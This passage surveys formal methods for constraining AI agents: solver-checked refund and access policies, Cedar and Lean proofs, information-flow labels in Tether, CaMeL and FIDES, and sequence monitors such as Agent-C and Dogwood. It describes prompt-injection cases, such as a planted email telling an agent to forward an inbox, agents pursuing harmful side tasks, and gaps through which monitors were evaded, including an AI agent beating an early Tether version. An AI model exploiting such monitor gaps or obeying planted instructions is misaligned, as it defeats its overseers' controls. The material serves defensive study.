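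A team building a constraint layer most needs to know how often a formula written from an ordinary company policy permits exactly what the policy's owner intended, and none of these results measures that. Company policies tend to be far less explicit than benchmark descriptions, and they don't come with a reference formula to compare against.

### Finding formulas that are well-formed and wrong

One of Mondl and colleagues' rules is described as forbidding certain medical queries "with no patient_id", but its code searches the arguments for the text `"patient_id":null`. If an agent omits the field, that text is absent and the rule doesn't fire, so the query goes through unless another rule or the tool itself rejects it. A checker reports no error because the rule's syntax is valid, it fits the schema, and it does block some queries.

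A critic might detect the gap, but critics also make mistakes. Rosa and colleagues compared a critic based on GPT-4.1-mini with their own judgement on 24 translations, and its verdicts matched theirs on 13. It accepted three of the seven unfaithful translations and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones. A stronger model would presumably do better, and teams can also look for errors in several other ways.

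To check coverage, someone lists every statement in the source document next to the rules that implement it. Amazon's service drafts this list. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes a "fidelity report" that splits the document into individual statements and links each rule and variable to the statements that support it. Reviewers can use the list to find statements that still need rules, as well as rules that no statement supports, like the ban on routine orders. Unsupported rules were either invented or taken from elsewhere.

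If several independent translations of the same sentence into a formal specification disagree, the sentence may be ambiguous. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) uses this method to find ambiguity in requirements for medical-device software. Amazon's service likewise returns two competing interpretations, with a scenario in which they lead to different results.

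People can write example cases by hand, concentrating on boundaries and exceptions. A solver can also generate cases from the formula, each with the outcome the formula implies. A reviewer then judges whether that outcome is what the company wants, because any formula would pass tests generated from itself.

The team uses mutation to check whether the cases are thorough enough: it deliberately introduces errors into the formula and reruns the cases. In the airline example, changing $\ge$ to $>$ flips the answer for the flight that is exactly five hours late, and deleting $\neg\text{flew}(b)$ from reading $B$ flips it for the passenger who flew. But replacing the announced delay with the actual one might not change any answers, because no row in the table distinguishes them. The team then needs another case, such as a flight with an announced delay of six hours that leaves after four.

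A formal rule can be true of every trace and therefore block nothing. Specialists call such a rule vacuous. For example, if the formula mentions a tool called `refund` but the real tool is called `process_refund`, the condition "if the agent calls `refund`" is never met. A schema built from the real tools prevents this mistake, and according to Buliani and colleagues, Amazon's policy product also warns about permissions that permit nothing and prohibitions that forbid nothing. A solver can only find rules that *no* request could trigger, so it also helps to count how often each rule fires on recorded runs. Ten of Mondl and colleagues' 39 prohibitions are missing from their count of firings. The recorded agents may not have tried to do what those ten rules prohibit, but a rule that never fires is worth testing on a hand-made case that should trigger it.

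Translating a written policy into logic can introduce contradictions. Ryanair's policy first states that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and lists exceptions later. The automatic translation turned the general statement and the exception for passengers refused boarding into two unconditional rules, which together made such a passenger both eligible and ineligible. In logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover that didn't check for one could "prove" either answer. Amazon's service reported the case as impossible and identified the two conflicting rules. Writing the exception into the general rule fixes the contradiction.

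A reader who doesn't know logic can check a formula by comparing an English translation of it with the original rule. The translation should follow a fixed procedure, because a language model might hide the error the reader is looking for. An and colleagues use templates such as "if … then …" for this reason. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) found that language models explain access policies fluently but can't reliably reason about their exact meaning. The paper's tool computes the set of requests that a policy allows and uses a language model only to simplify the description of that set. In a user study, the tool raised reviewers' accuracy from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change.

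### What people still have to decide

These methods turn a vague worry about the formula into specific questions, such as whether a passenger who flew six hours late gets a refund. An and colleagues found another such question in the same document, which covers a death before the day of travel but not one on the day itself. Somebody with authority over the policy has to answer these questions. A model may well guess what the airline would say, but the airline isn't bound by that guess.

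Such review is slow but can improve results. It took several person-hours for the Ryanair policy. Afterwards, on 62 test questions, the service approved 20 of the 44 correct answers, up from 11, and no wrong answers, down from two. The test was small, and the reviewers had used about two thirds of the questions while revising the rules, so the improvement on new questions may be smaller.

People also have to decide what the formal vocabulary leaves out. AWS gives the example of a student who claims, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine, the service may find the claim valid. It will probably list the word "fake" among the parts it couldn't translate, and someone has to read that list and decide whether to add a variable.

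Someone also has to be responsible for choosing each numeric limit. If a hospital limits queries to 50 records, a solver can prove that no larger query gets past the rule, but it could prove the same about a limit of 5,000. The person who sets the limit has to know how clinicians use the records.

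## Checking rules for single actions with a solver

Once a limit has an owner and a formula, an SMT solver can check whether a company's whole set of rules respects it. The solver does this by searching for a violation. An engineer joins three conditions into one formula:

$$D(x) \land \text{allow}(x) \land \neg\,\text{good}(x)$$

Here $x$ is a single request, $D$ describes which requests are possible, $\text{allow}$ is the policy, and $\text{good}$ is the property the company wants. If some values make the formula true, the solver returns "SAT" (satisfiable), and those values describe a request that the policy allows but shouldn't. If the solver proves that no such values exist, it returns "UNSAT", and every possible request that the policy allows has the property.

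### A refund policy with a hole

Suppose a retailer's agent makes refunds on behalf of staff. For each request, the constraint layer receives the amount in dollars, $a$, the number of days since delivery, $d$, whether the staff member is a supervisor, $s$, and whether the manufacturer has recalled the product, $r$. Three rules permit refunds, and a request needs to match only one of them:

1. Anyone may refund up to $500 within 30 days of delivery.
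2. Supervisors may make any refund.
3. Anyone may refund a recalled product.

Somebody added the third rule during a recall, so that customers could return old kettles after the 30 days were up, and forgot to repeat the limit. The retailer wants only supervisors to refund more than $500, so the query is

$$a > 0 \land d \ge 0 \land \big((a \le 500 \land d \le 30) \lor s \lor r\big) \land a > 500 \land \neg s$$

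The last two conditions are the negated property. They rule out the first two alternatives in the large bracket, because the amount can't be both above 500 and at most 500, and $s$ must be false. Only $r$ is left, so the solver sets it to true, picks any numbers that fit, and returns something like $a = 501$, $d = 0$, $s = \text{false}$, $r = \text{true}$. This means a junior employee's agent can refund $501, or even $50,000, for a recalled kettle.

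The repair is to add the limit to the third rule, and the second query becomes

$$a > 0 \land d \ge 0 \land \big((a \le 500 \land d \le 30) \lor s \lor (r \land a \le 500)\big) \land a > 500 \land \neg s$$

Now all three alternatives contradict the negated property, so the solver returns UNSAT. That is a proof for every amount and every date.

A policy that blocked all refunds would pass this query too. The team should therefore also ask whether the repaired rules ever refuse a recalled product at $500 or less:

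$$r \land 0 < a \le 500 \land d \ge 0 \land \neg\,\text{allow}$$

This is also UNSAT, so the third rule still works. Both proofs assume that $r$ is correct, so, like the order date, it should come from the retailer's own records.

### Ten refunds of $100

Suppose the retailer also wants to cap the total refunded on each order at $500. The agent makes ten refunds of $100 on the same order within 30 days. Rule 1 permits each refund, so the customer receives $1,000.

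The proof above is still correct, but its formula has no variable for earlier refunds, so it can't express the cap. If the layer supplies the running total for each order, a solver can check the cap as easily as the other rules. The guarantee then also depends on the code that updates the total, and proving that the total stays correct requires reasoning about sequences of actions.

### Why Cedar leaves things out

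Solvers don't always reach an answer. For example, a formula about every member of an infinite set can keep a solver running until somebody stops it. To avoid this, Cedar leaves out loops and restricts its rules in other ways. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cedar* that rules can't change stored data and can multiply a variable only by a constant.

Groups were harder to handle. Cedar lets a team belong to another team, and real hierarchies never contain cycles. A rule that matches only if team A is inside team B and team B is inside team A can therefore never match, but without a constraint against cycles, a solver will report a "counterexample" in which it does. Applying that constraint to every possible team would bring back the original problem, because it would be a statement about unlimited teams. Evaluating any one rule involves only a finite number of users, teams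 and resources, so Cutler and colleagues apply the constraint to just those. They proved on paper that this is enough for the analysis to be sound and complete.

*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) replaced the pen-and-paper argument with a machine-checked proof in Lean. Its theorems cover both the translation from Cedar rules to a formula and the translation from the solver's answer back to a concrete request. The second translation needed its own proof because the solver's raw answer can contain impossible details in parts that the formula doesn't constrain, such as a course category that is its own ancestor. SymCert repairs these details before it reports the counterexample. The work took 158 hours of modelling and 505 hours of proof, and it exposed subtle bugs in how the translation simplified formulas and passed on errors. The proofs assume that the solver, cvc5, is correct.

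Once that work was done, Torlak modelled and proved five analyses in one working day. One checks whether a policy denies everything, another checks whether it allows everything, and the other three compare two policies. On Amazon's published examples, the median query took less than 40 milliseconds to solve.

Besides the priority of prohibitions, Disselkoen and colleagues proved in Lean that the engine that applies the rules denies any request no rule permits, that the order of the rules never affects the result, and that the engine always finishes. Their hardest proof was about Cedar's validator, which checks rules against a list of the available actions and fields. They proved that a rule the validator accepts never causes a type error when it runs, such as comparing a number with a name. This matters for safety because Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error, so a faulty prohibition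 would silently fail to block the request.

### Testing the production engine against the model

Disselkoen and colleagues considered proving the production Rust code correct directly, but in 2024 the available tools couldn't handle much of Rust's standard library. So they instead compare the code with the Lean model on random inputs, a method called differential testing.

The quality of this evidence depends on the test inputs. If a program generated rules and requests independently, they would mostly refer to things that don't exist, and the tests would exercise little except the error handling. The team's generator therefore invents a schema first, then data that fits it, and then rules and requests about that data. Still, in a typical run 35.5% of the conditions were just "true" or "false". Such conditions test almost nothing, so the team wrote another generator that produces richer expressions.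 Each test runs for six hours a day.

The tests found, for example, that the Rust code accepted a number format in internet addresses that the model rejected. But they missed a mistake in the Rust version of `in`, the operator that checks whether someone belongs to a group, because no generated input triggered it. The team has since fixed the mistake. I still consider this a serious miss, because a rule about supervisors may well depend on that operator, and every theorem about the model was true even while the Rust code was wrong.

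### Cedar at the tool boundary

Amazon made its Cedar-based constraint layer for agents generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Its gateway checks each tool call and also omits from the model's tool list any tool that the current rules would always deny.

The solver runs earlier, when someone writes a rule or attaches a set of rules to the gateway. In an AWS example, one rule allows gold customers refunds below $100, and another forbids refunds below $500 to gold and platinum customers. In Cedar, a prohibition overrides a permission, so the first rule has no effect. The analysis reports such conflicts, and the gateway rejects the rules until the author fixes them.

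These automatic checks look for faults that would be suspicious in any policy, such as a rule that permits nothing. They wouldn't flag the recall rule in the refund example, because it permits some requests, refuses others and duplicates nothing. To find that hole, the retailer has to supply the property to check. It can do this by writing the limit as a second policy, "permit if the amount is at most $500 or the user is a supervisor", and comparing the two with the open-source tool from AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*. Before the repair, the tool should report "incomparable", because each policy allows something that the other doesn't. After the repair, it should report that the refund rules are "less permissive" than the limit, which is the result the retailer wants.

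The same comparison is useful when someone tidies up a policy. In AWS's example, a developer splits one rule for a photo-sharing site into three that look equivalent. The tool reports that the new version allows less, because a separate ban on viewing private photos now also applies to the photos' owners.

### From rule languages to checked rules

Early rule languages for agents enforced rules without proving anything about them. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) builds each rule from a triggering event, a condition and a response. One rule fires before a bank transfer, checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and if so asks the user to confirm. In experiments, the rules stopped over 90% of unsafe runs by coding agents, but *AgentSpec* does not use a solver to look for unsafe transfers that the rules miss.

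Progent appeared a month later, with rules that allow or forbid tool calls based on the tool's name and arguments. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes Progent's early checks as a type checker and a detector for overlapping conditions. It also notes that Progent can update its rules during a task, so text planted in a tool's output might cause an update that loosens them.

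The revised paper, *Progent* by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), uses a solver to address this. Whenever a language model proposes new rules, the solver looks for a call that they allow and the old ones don't:

$$\text{allow}_{\text{new}}(x) \land \neg\,\text{allow}_{\text{old}}(x)$$

A rule update that adds no new permissions takes effect automatically, and any other update needs approval. Suppose a user asks an agent to work through a to-do list, and one of the emails it reads contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if the model is deceived and proposes a rule that permits sending email, the solver detects the new permission and the approver can refuse it.

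Shi and colleagues prove that in their system, Progent, an agent's permissions can't expand without approval. The proof doesn't establish that the initial rules, which a language model writes from the user's request, are right. It also gives little protection if whoever reviews the updates approves them all, which is one of the available settings. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, Progent cut the rate of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and 6% of updates needed approval.

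### Before deployment or on every action

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies the solver to the whole policy before the agent starts work. A language model drafts rules from tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and past attacks. The rules refer to a fixed set of facts, called records, such as whether a call sends data outside the company and whether an argument came from untrusted text. The solver, Z3, then searches for a combination of records and a decision that fits the rules but breaks a security requirement. Any such combination is a gap or a conflict and goes back for redrafting. The rules go into use only when every query returns UNSAT, and administrators also review them. At run time, ordinary code evaluates the rules without the solver.

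The proof covers every combination of records but doesn't show that the records are accurate. A language model fills in some of them during the run, including an argument's source. If it labels an attacker's address as the user's own, the verified rules will produce the wrong decision.

ActGov also reduces the share of tasks that the agent completes. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks change as the agent works, successful attacks fell from 8.6% to 0.7%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 77% to 60%. The rules that Zhang and colleagues had developed on AgentDojo also passed their solver checks, but when they used those rules on AgentDyn, the agent completed only 10% of the tasks, though no attacks succeeded.

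Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, call Z3 on every action instead. The agent must express each action as a structured request $j$. Fixed code translates the request into logic, and the solver checks

$$s \land [\![j]\!] \land \Phi$$

where $s$ is the current state, $[\![j]\!]$ is the translated request and $\Phi$ is the list of safety rules. The meaning of the answers is the reverse of ActGov's. SAT means that the action is consistent with the rules and may run, and UNSAT means that the layer blocks it.

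This reversal is safe only if the formula fixes every relevant value. If a request left out the amount and the translation treated it as unknown, Z3 could set it to zero and approve the request. Wu and colleagues' design rejects requests that don't fit a strict format and treats the extracted values as constants. But once every value is constant, the solver has almost nothing to search for, and an ordinary comparison would often give the same answer. The solver is much more useful before deployment, when the check has to cover requests that nobody has made yet.

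The design does keep a running total. In a simulated payment system with a daily limit of $500, the state includes the amount already sent, so the layer would allow five transfers of $100 and block the sixth. It blocked all the attacks in this test, using an average of 0.44 milliseconds of solver time per decision. The rule-based system used for comparison often failed, but it had no memory, so the result is better evidence for keeping a total than for using a solver.

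Wu and colleagues' theorem covers any finite run $s_0, j_1, s_1, \ldots, j_n, s_n$, even if the model is hostile and knows all the rules:

$$s_0 \models \Phi \;\Rightarrow\; \forall k \le n:\ s_k \models \Phi$$

If the starting state satisfies the safety rules, so does every later state. This follows by induction, because a blocked action leaves the state unchanged and an allowed action leads to a state the solver has found consistent with the rules. The theorem assumes that every action is checked (complete mediation) and that the model can't alter the rules or the recorded state.

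It also needs an assumption that Wu and colleagues call "Structured Intent Fidelity", which requires the extracted parameters to match the real intent behind the action. The proof depends on this to show that the action does what the formula describes and has no other effects. This assumption is the main difficulty. An engineer can check it for a payment tool that takes only an account and an amount by reading the tool's code. But when a tool runs any script the agent writes, the parameters show little about what will happen, and Wu and colleagues consider reliably translating such open-ended actions an unsolved problem.

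## Proving rules about sequences of actions and flows of data

The same command can be safe at one point in a run and harmful at another. In the earlier example, an agent uploads a status report to an outside website, overwrites the file with the company's confidential server inventory, and uploads it again. Both uploads name the same file and destination, so a rule that looks at one request at a time has to allow both or block both.

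Sistla and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities built Tether to distinguish the two uploads by the label on the file. This approach, called information-flow control, labels data by secrecy or trustworthiness and restricts where labelled data may go.

### Labels that follow the data

Tether's secrecy labels run from least to most strict:

$$\text{Public} \sqsubset \text{Internal} \sqsubset \text{Sensitive} \sqsubset \text{Secret}$$

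When data with two different labels mixes, the result needs a label at least as strict as both. The least strict label that qualifies is their join, written $x \sqcup y$. For example, the join of Public and Sensitive is Sensitive. Tether has a second scale, for integrity, on which Untrusted is stricter than Trusted, and every piece of data gets a label from each scale. Mixing (Secret, Trusted) with (Public, Untrusted) gives (Secret, Untrusted). Neither of the mixed pairs is stricter than the other, but they still have a join. A lattice is an ordered set in which any two elements have a join and a greatest lower bound.

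The security state has three parts:

$$S = \langle T, P, \sigma \rangle$$

$T$ is the label of the agent's context, meaning all the text the model is currently working from. $P$ records whether the agent has ordinary or administrator privileges, and $\sigma$ gives the label of each file and server. Tether models eleven kinds of action and has a rule for how each one changes the state. Three of those rules, leaving out the separate labels for things like a file's size, are

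$$\text{read}(r):\quad T' = T \sqcup \sigma(r)$$

$$\text{write}(r):\quad \sigma'(r) = \sigma(r) \sqcup T$$

$$\text{copy}(s, d):\quad \sigma'(d) = \sigma(s) \sqcup \text{loc}(d)$$

A prime marks the value after the action, and $\text{loc}(d)$ is the label of the folder that contains $d$, here Public. Reading a file raises the context's label because the file's contents are now in the context. Anything the agent then writes could include material from its context, so the written file takes on that label too. Copying passes the source's label directly to the destination and leaves $T$ unchanged, because the contents never enter the context.

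The policy for the example is that the agent may upload a file only if its label is Public.

| Step | Check | Verdict | Report's label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | Public |
| Upload the report | Public is allowed | allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory (Sensitive) over the report | no rule applies | allow | Sensitive |
| Upload the report again | Sensitive is too strict | block | Sensitive |

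The agent can't get around the upload restriction by copying data through temporary files, because every copy takes on its source's label. If the agent overwrites the report with a public template, the report's label goes back to Public, and the agent can upload the file again.

Tether's full policy also checks $T$, since an agent that has read the inventory could type it into a message. None of the eleven actions lowers $T$, so once the agent has read the inventory into its context, it can't upload anything to an outside host for the rest of the run, even a public file.

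### A proof that covers every length of run

The same method can protect data that the agent should never see, such as a private key. One of Tether's rules allows a read only if the file's label is Sensitive or lower. We need to prove that $T$ never becomes Secret, however many actions the agent takes. In this proof, $\sqsubseteq$ means "no stricter than" and compares only secrecy labels.

The **base case** is that $T_0 \sqsubseteq \text{Sensitive}$ before the first action. We assume this, and it holds in Tether because the context begins as Public.

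**Inductive step.** Suppose $T_n \sqsubseteq \text{Sensitive}$ after $n$ actions, and consider the next one.

- If the monitor blocks it, the state stays the same, so $T_{n+1} = T_n$.
- If it is a permitted read of file $r$, the rule guarantees that $\sigma_n(r) \sqsubseteq \text{Sensitive}$. The new context label is $T_n \sqcup \sigma_n(r)$. Sensitive is at least as strict as both labels, and the join is the *least* strict label with that property, so $T_{n+1} \sqsubseteq \text{Sensitive}$.
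- If the agent receives data from a server, a similar rule applies to the server's label and the argument is the same.
- No other action changes $T$.

So the claim holds after $n+1$ actions whenever it holds after $n$, and therefore after any number.

However, this proof covers only labels. It never uses the copy rule, so it would remain valid even if copying a secret file produced a file labelled Public, which the agent could then read. Sistla and colleagues' theorem therefore also covers where the data goes, independently of the labels. To prove that part, one can show that every file holding data from a secret file has the label Secret. Copying preserves this property because Secret is the strictest label, so joining it with any label gives Secret.

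The rules do not track data that is sent to a server and later returned. Uploading a file does not change any labels, and the policy lets secret files go to servers on the local machine. If such a server later returned the file, the data would arrive under the server's own label. An operator would have to label that server Secret to keep its replies out of the agent's context.

### Lean as a policy tool

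The hand proof above covers one rule in a simplified policy. Sistla and colleagues tested a policy with 24 rules: seven protect secrets and trusted files, six protect system files, ten govern network traffic and one limits administrator privileges. Many contain exceptions, and an exception in one rule could undo the purpose of another. The team therefore wrote the policy language in Lean and had Lean check the proofs.

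A query names a policy, the permitted starting states and a bad state, such as "the context is Secret". The theorem to prove is

$$\forall\, \bar{a}:\quad \neg\,\text{bad}\big(\text{exec}(S_0, \bar{a})\big)$$

where $\bar{a}$ is any finite sequence of actions and $\text{exec}$ gives the state it leads to. In Lean, a sequence is either empty or a shorter sequence with one more action. A proof by induction has to deal with both possibilities, and Lean rejects it if any kind of action is missing. This is how a proof of finite length can cover runs of a million steps.

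A language model writes the proofs, and Lean rejects any that are mistaken. If the model can't find a proof, it looks for a counterexample, a sequence that reaches the bad state, which Lean can also check. If it finds neither within its search limit, the question stays open. People still have to check the theorem statements.

The team proved seven invariants, meaning properties that hold throughout every permitted run:

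- Secret data never enters the agent's context.
- An agent that has seen sensitive, secret or untrusted data can't gain administrator privileges.
- The agent can't change protected system files, apart from listed exceptions.
- After seeing sensitive, secret or untrusted data, it can't change even the excepted files, other than caches.
- Secret data stays on local hosts, and sensitive data reaches only those hosts and the application's own services.
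- No data goes to a host on the blocklist.
- If a task has a list of allowed hosts, the agent can't contact any other outside host.

Tether also uses Lean to run the policy. The monitor executes the same definitions that appear in the theorems, so the policy has no separate production version like Cedar's Rust engine. Sistla and colleagues suggest that a busier system could add a production version and test it against the Lean version, as the Cedar team does.

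### From terminal commands to modelled actions

The theorems are about actions such as "copy", but the agent types commands, and a command that runs a script reveals little about which files the script will access. Tether determines this by running the command in its disposable sandbox. A component called Isolate records the script's system calls, which are requests to the operating system for operations such as opening files, reading them or sending data. Isolate also holds outgoing network requests in a proxy until the policy allows them.

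Isolate turns the record into modelled actions by tracking which files each process has read. If a process then writes a file, Isolate reports a copy when the process had read one file and a concatenation when it had read several. If the process prints to the terminal, Isolate reports that the agent has read all of those files, because the output goes into the agent's context.

Nobody has proved that this inference is right, so the team tested it. Their fuzzer, a program that generates random test cases, starts from a diagram of how data should move between labelled files. It carries out each movement by a randomly chosen method, such as an ordinary copy command, a chain of programs or a direct transfer inside the kernel, then compares Tether's verdict and final labels with those the diagram implies. The team also had an AI agent try to defeat the monitor on ten tasks. The agent succeeded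 40% of the time against an early version and never against the third version, after the team fixed gaps such as untracked second names for the same file. These tests are good evidence about the methods the fuzzer and the agent tried, but they don't extend the theorem to system calls.

### What Tether blocked and what was out of scope

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from MonitoringBenchHonest, a system administration benchmark, and LinuxArena, a benchmark for software engineering on live services. Each contains harmless runs and runs in which the agent also pursued a harmful side task.

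| Benchmark | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| LinuxArena | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| Total | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |

These are only the "in-scope" runs, in which every action ran in the foreground, Isolate could trace it and Tether had a rule for its effects. This selection excludes many of the cases that would be hardest for a monitor like this. By the team's count, 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs needed someone or something to inspect the content, for example because the harm lay in the meaning of code the agent was allowed to edit. The paper doesn't make clear what totals these percentages are based on. Other runs used databases or background processes, whose effects Tether doesn't model. Tether can detect such activity and block it or ask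 the user, but doing so would interrupt a lot of ordinary work.

So the perfect score means that Tether stopped every attack whose steps it could represent. Even within that scope, it could do worse on new tasks, because the team refined its policy by running drafts on benchmark traces. The team also used the descriptions of the main tasks, but not those of the harmful side tasks, to set labels and allowed hosts.

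Of the 74 wrongly blocked runs, 50 involved unrequested edits to protected files, often while installing software, and seven involved undeclared hosts. Sistla and colleagues regard those blocks as correct under the policy, though a user whose installation fails may disagree. The other 17 came from commands that searched large parts of the disk, opening secret files along with everything else. System calls don't show whether the result depended on what was in the secret files.

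Even a low false-alarm rate becomes a burden when attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 were malicious, a system with a 4.7% false-alarm rate would block about 46 harmless runs for every attack it stopped.

The team also tested the learned filter in Claude Code on these runs. With its default settings, the filter blocked 315 of the 344 harmful runs and 155 of the 1,590 harmless ones. When the researchers gave it Tether's policy as text, it blocked 307 harmful runs and 55 harmless ones. On LinuxArena alone, the filter with the policy missed two of 145 attacks and raised a third as many false alarms as Tether. But the comparison leaves out the runs where a filter that reads content should have its greatest advantage.

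### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Tether lets the model read untrusted text and limits what it can do afterwards. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues built at Google DeepMind in 2025, keeps such text away from the model that makes the plan. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's design. A privileged model receives only the user's trusted request and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. A quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted material and extracts the values the plan needs. An interpreter then runs the plan and calls the tools.

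Suppose the plan is to read a channel's messages, find Bob's email address in them and send him the time of a meeting. A planted message can't add a step, because the privileged model never reads it. It can still trick the quarantined model into returning an attacker's address. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it, and a policy checks these records before each tool call. A policy that forbids sending messages to an address from an untrusted source would block this call. It would also block a call with Bob's real address, unless it treats the channel as trusted.

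CaMeL's policies are ordinary Python functions that take one call and the history of its arguments as input. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that this gives no natural way to state a requirement about a whole run, such as "every open incident ticket must be closed or escalated before the agent finishes". *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that Python's flexible types and error handling make the plans hard to analyse in advance and rule out strong guarantees about information flow.

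*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which uses labels much like Tether's but lets the planning model see some results as it works. A secrecy label can be the set of people who may read the data. If Ann, Bo and Cy may read one document and Bo, Cy and Di may read another, only Bo and Cy may read a summary of both. An agent may send data only to people in the data's set. Consequential tool calls, such as payments, may depend only on trusted data.

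Under these rules, once an agent in a simple loop reads one email from a stranger, its whole context becomes untrusted and it can't make a payment for the rest of the task. FIDES avoids this by hiding any result that would make the context's label stricter. It stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can still tell a tool to forward the variable's contents without reading them.

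Some tasks depend on the contents, though. To decide whether to create a calendar event, the agent has to check whether an email requests a meeting. FIDES can restrict a quarantined model to answering "yes" or "no", and a policy may accept this one bit from an untrusted source. An attacker can still choose the bit, but can't use it to deliver new instructions.

Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking of this kind can enforce explicit secrecy. Let $g$ be the combined effect of the tool calls in a run so far, and let $=_L$ mean that two sets of stored data agree on everything public. Then

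$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_L g(d_2)$$

If two starting situations differ only in their secrets, the same calls must leave the same public data in both. The formula holds the sequence of calls fixed, so it doesn't cover secrets that influence which calls the agent makes. For example, an agent that sends a harmless greeting only when a salary exceeds some figure reveals one bit about the salary. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would mean banning nearly all public actions after the agent handles secret data.

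On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an agent without these protections. None succeeded against FIDES with its policies, although the benchmark's automatic scoring counted three successes that the researchers rejected after inspecting them. The researchers had marked as untrusted exactly the fields that AgentDojo's attacks use. The result shows that the rules work when the labels are right, but a company wouldn't know in advance which fields an attacker would choose.

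The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents based on GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loop, no policy | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Simple loop with policy | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policy | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES recovers some of the performance lost to the policy, except in travel, where the policy permits most of the necessary tools and GPT-4o often misused the variables. A better model, o1, raised FIDES's travel score to 68%, and newer models would probably handle variables better still. But some of the loss is deliberate and would remain with any model, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also what a prompt injection tries to make it do.

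### Rules about order

When a policy concerns the order of actions rather than where data goes, a monitor can keep the list of past calls instead of labels. Agent-C, the system by Kamath and colleagues behind the shop and customer-lookup rules discussed earlier, checks each proposed call against that list with the solver Z3. It asks whether

$$[\![\tau \cdot a]\!] \land \Psi$$

is satisfiable, where $\tau$ is the trace so far, $a$ is the proposed call and $\Psi$ is the policy. The solver may fill in the rest of the run however it likes, so the question is whether *any* continuation would satisfy the policy. If the agent tries to open an order before identifying the customer, nothing it does later can repair that, and Agent-C rejects the call.

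This also lets the policy include rules about what must happen later, such as "close every file you open". The agent may open a file because it could still close it. When the model tries to finish, the solver checks whether the policy allows the run to end there. If a file is still open, Agent-C ends the run with an error marker. The theorem that completed runs obey the policy covers only runs that end without that marker. Agent-C can therefore detect that the agent left a file open, but it can't make the agent close it.

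After rejecting a call, Agent-C has the model generate another. With open-weight models, it can go back to the point where the call began and generate a different one, which takes fewer tokens than starting over. Agent-C also rejects a call if the solver gives no answer within two minutes, so a slow proof can't let a bad call through, though it can delay the agent.

In tests on τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 7% of ordinary retail tasks and 30% of airline tasks without Agent-C, and in none with it. The absence of violations follows from the theorem if the formal rules match the written policy, so task completion is more informative. With Agent-C, the share of tasks completed within the policy rose from 76.5% to 80.5% in retail and from 42.0% to 43.5% for the airline. In 17 retail tasks where the user pursued a forbidden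 goal, the agent carried it out in five without Agent-C and in none with it. With the open model Qwen3-32B, the checks increased the average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

Agent-C doesn't label data, so it wouldn't detect a copied secret in a permitted upload. It also assumes that no other process changes the shop's records while it checks a call. Bensalem and colleagues note that Agent-C's perfect conformance to the policy doesn't establish that the agent's surroundings are fit for the action.

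### Rules about event history, without the proof

Amazon has added a similar idea to its commercial constraint layer. Dogwood, by Marc Brooker, Joseph Tassarotti and Jean-Baptiste Tristan, extends Cedar with conditions on what the agent has already done. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), a rule can depend on whether something happened within a given period, how many times it happened, how many different values appeared, or what those values add up to. An example rule in AWS's documentation permits a transfer only to an account whose balance the agent has looked up within the past hour.

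A rule that limits a total can fail when an agent makes several calls at once. Suppose a rule caps total transfers at $5,000, and the agent requests three transfers of $2,000 before any has finished. If the rule counts only completed transfers, its total is still zero and it allows all three. If it counts requested transfers, it blocks the third. Both versions work correctly when each call finishes before the next begins, so a proof that assumes one call at a time would miss the error in the first version.

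Dogwood can express some rules about copied data, but it keeps a log of events and no label for each file. Sistla and colleagues work through the consequences. To block an upload of a copied inventory, a rule has to match the copy in the log. If the agent makes two copies in a row, the team needs another rule, and a third copy needs a third rule. If $m$ kinds of action can copy data, covering chains of up to $k$ copies takes

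$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} m^j$$

patterns. Three kinds of action and chains of up to four copies already require 120 patterns, and a fifth copy escapes them all. A broader rule could block uploads of every file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block a report made from a public template. Sistla and colleagues are describing a rival to their own system, but the arithmetic follows from Dogwood's lack of recursion.

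Every Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, but Dogwood has a larger drawback. InfoQ reports that Cedar's automated reasoning tools can't analyze a set of rules with conditions on history, which Amazon gives as its reason for making Dogwood a separate language. Dogwood can enforce a limit on a sequence of calls, but Amazon's tools can't prove in advance that the rules as a whole will keep calls within that limit.

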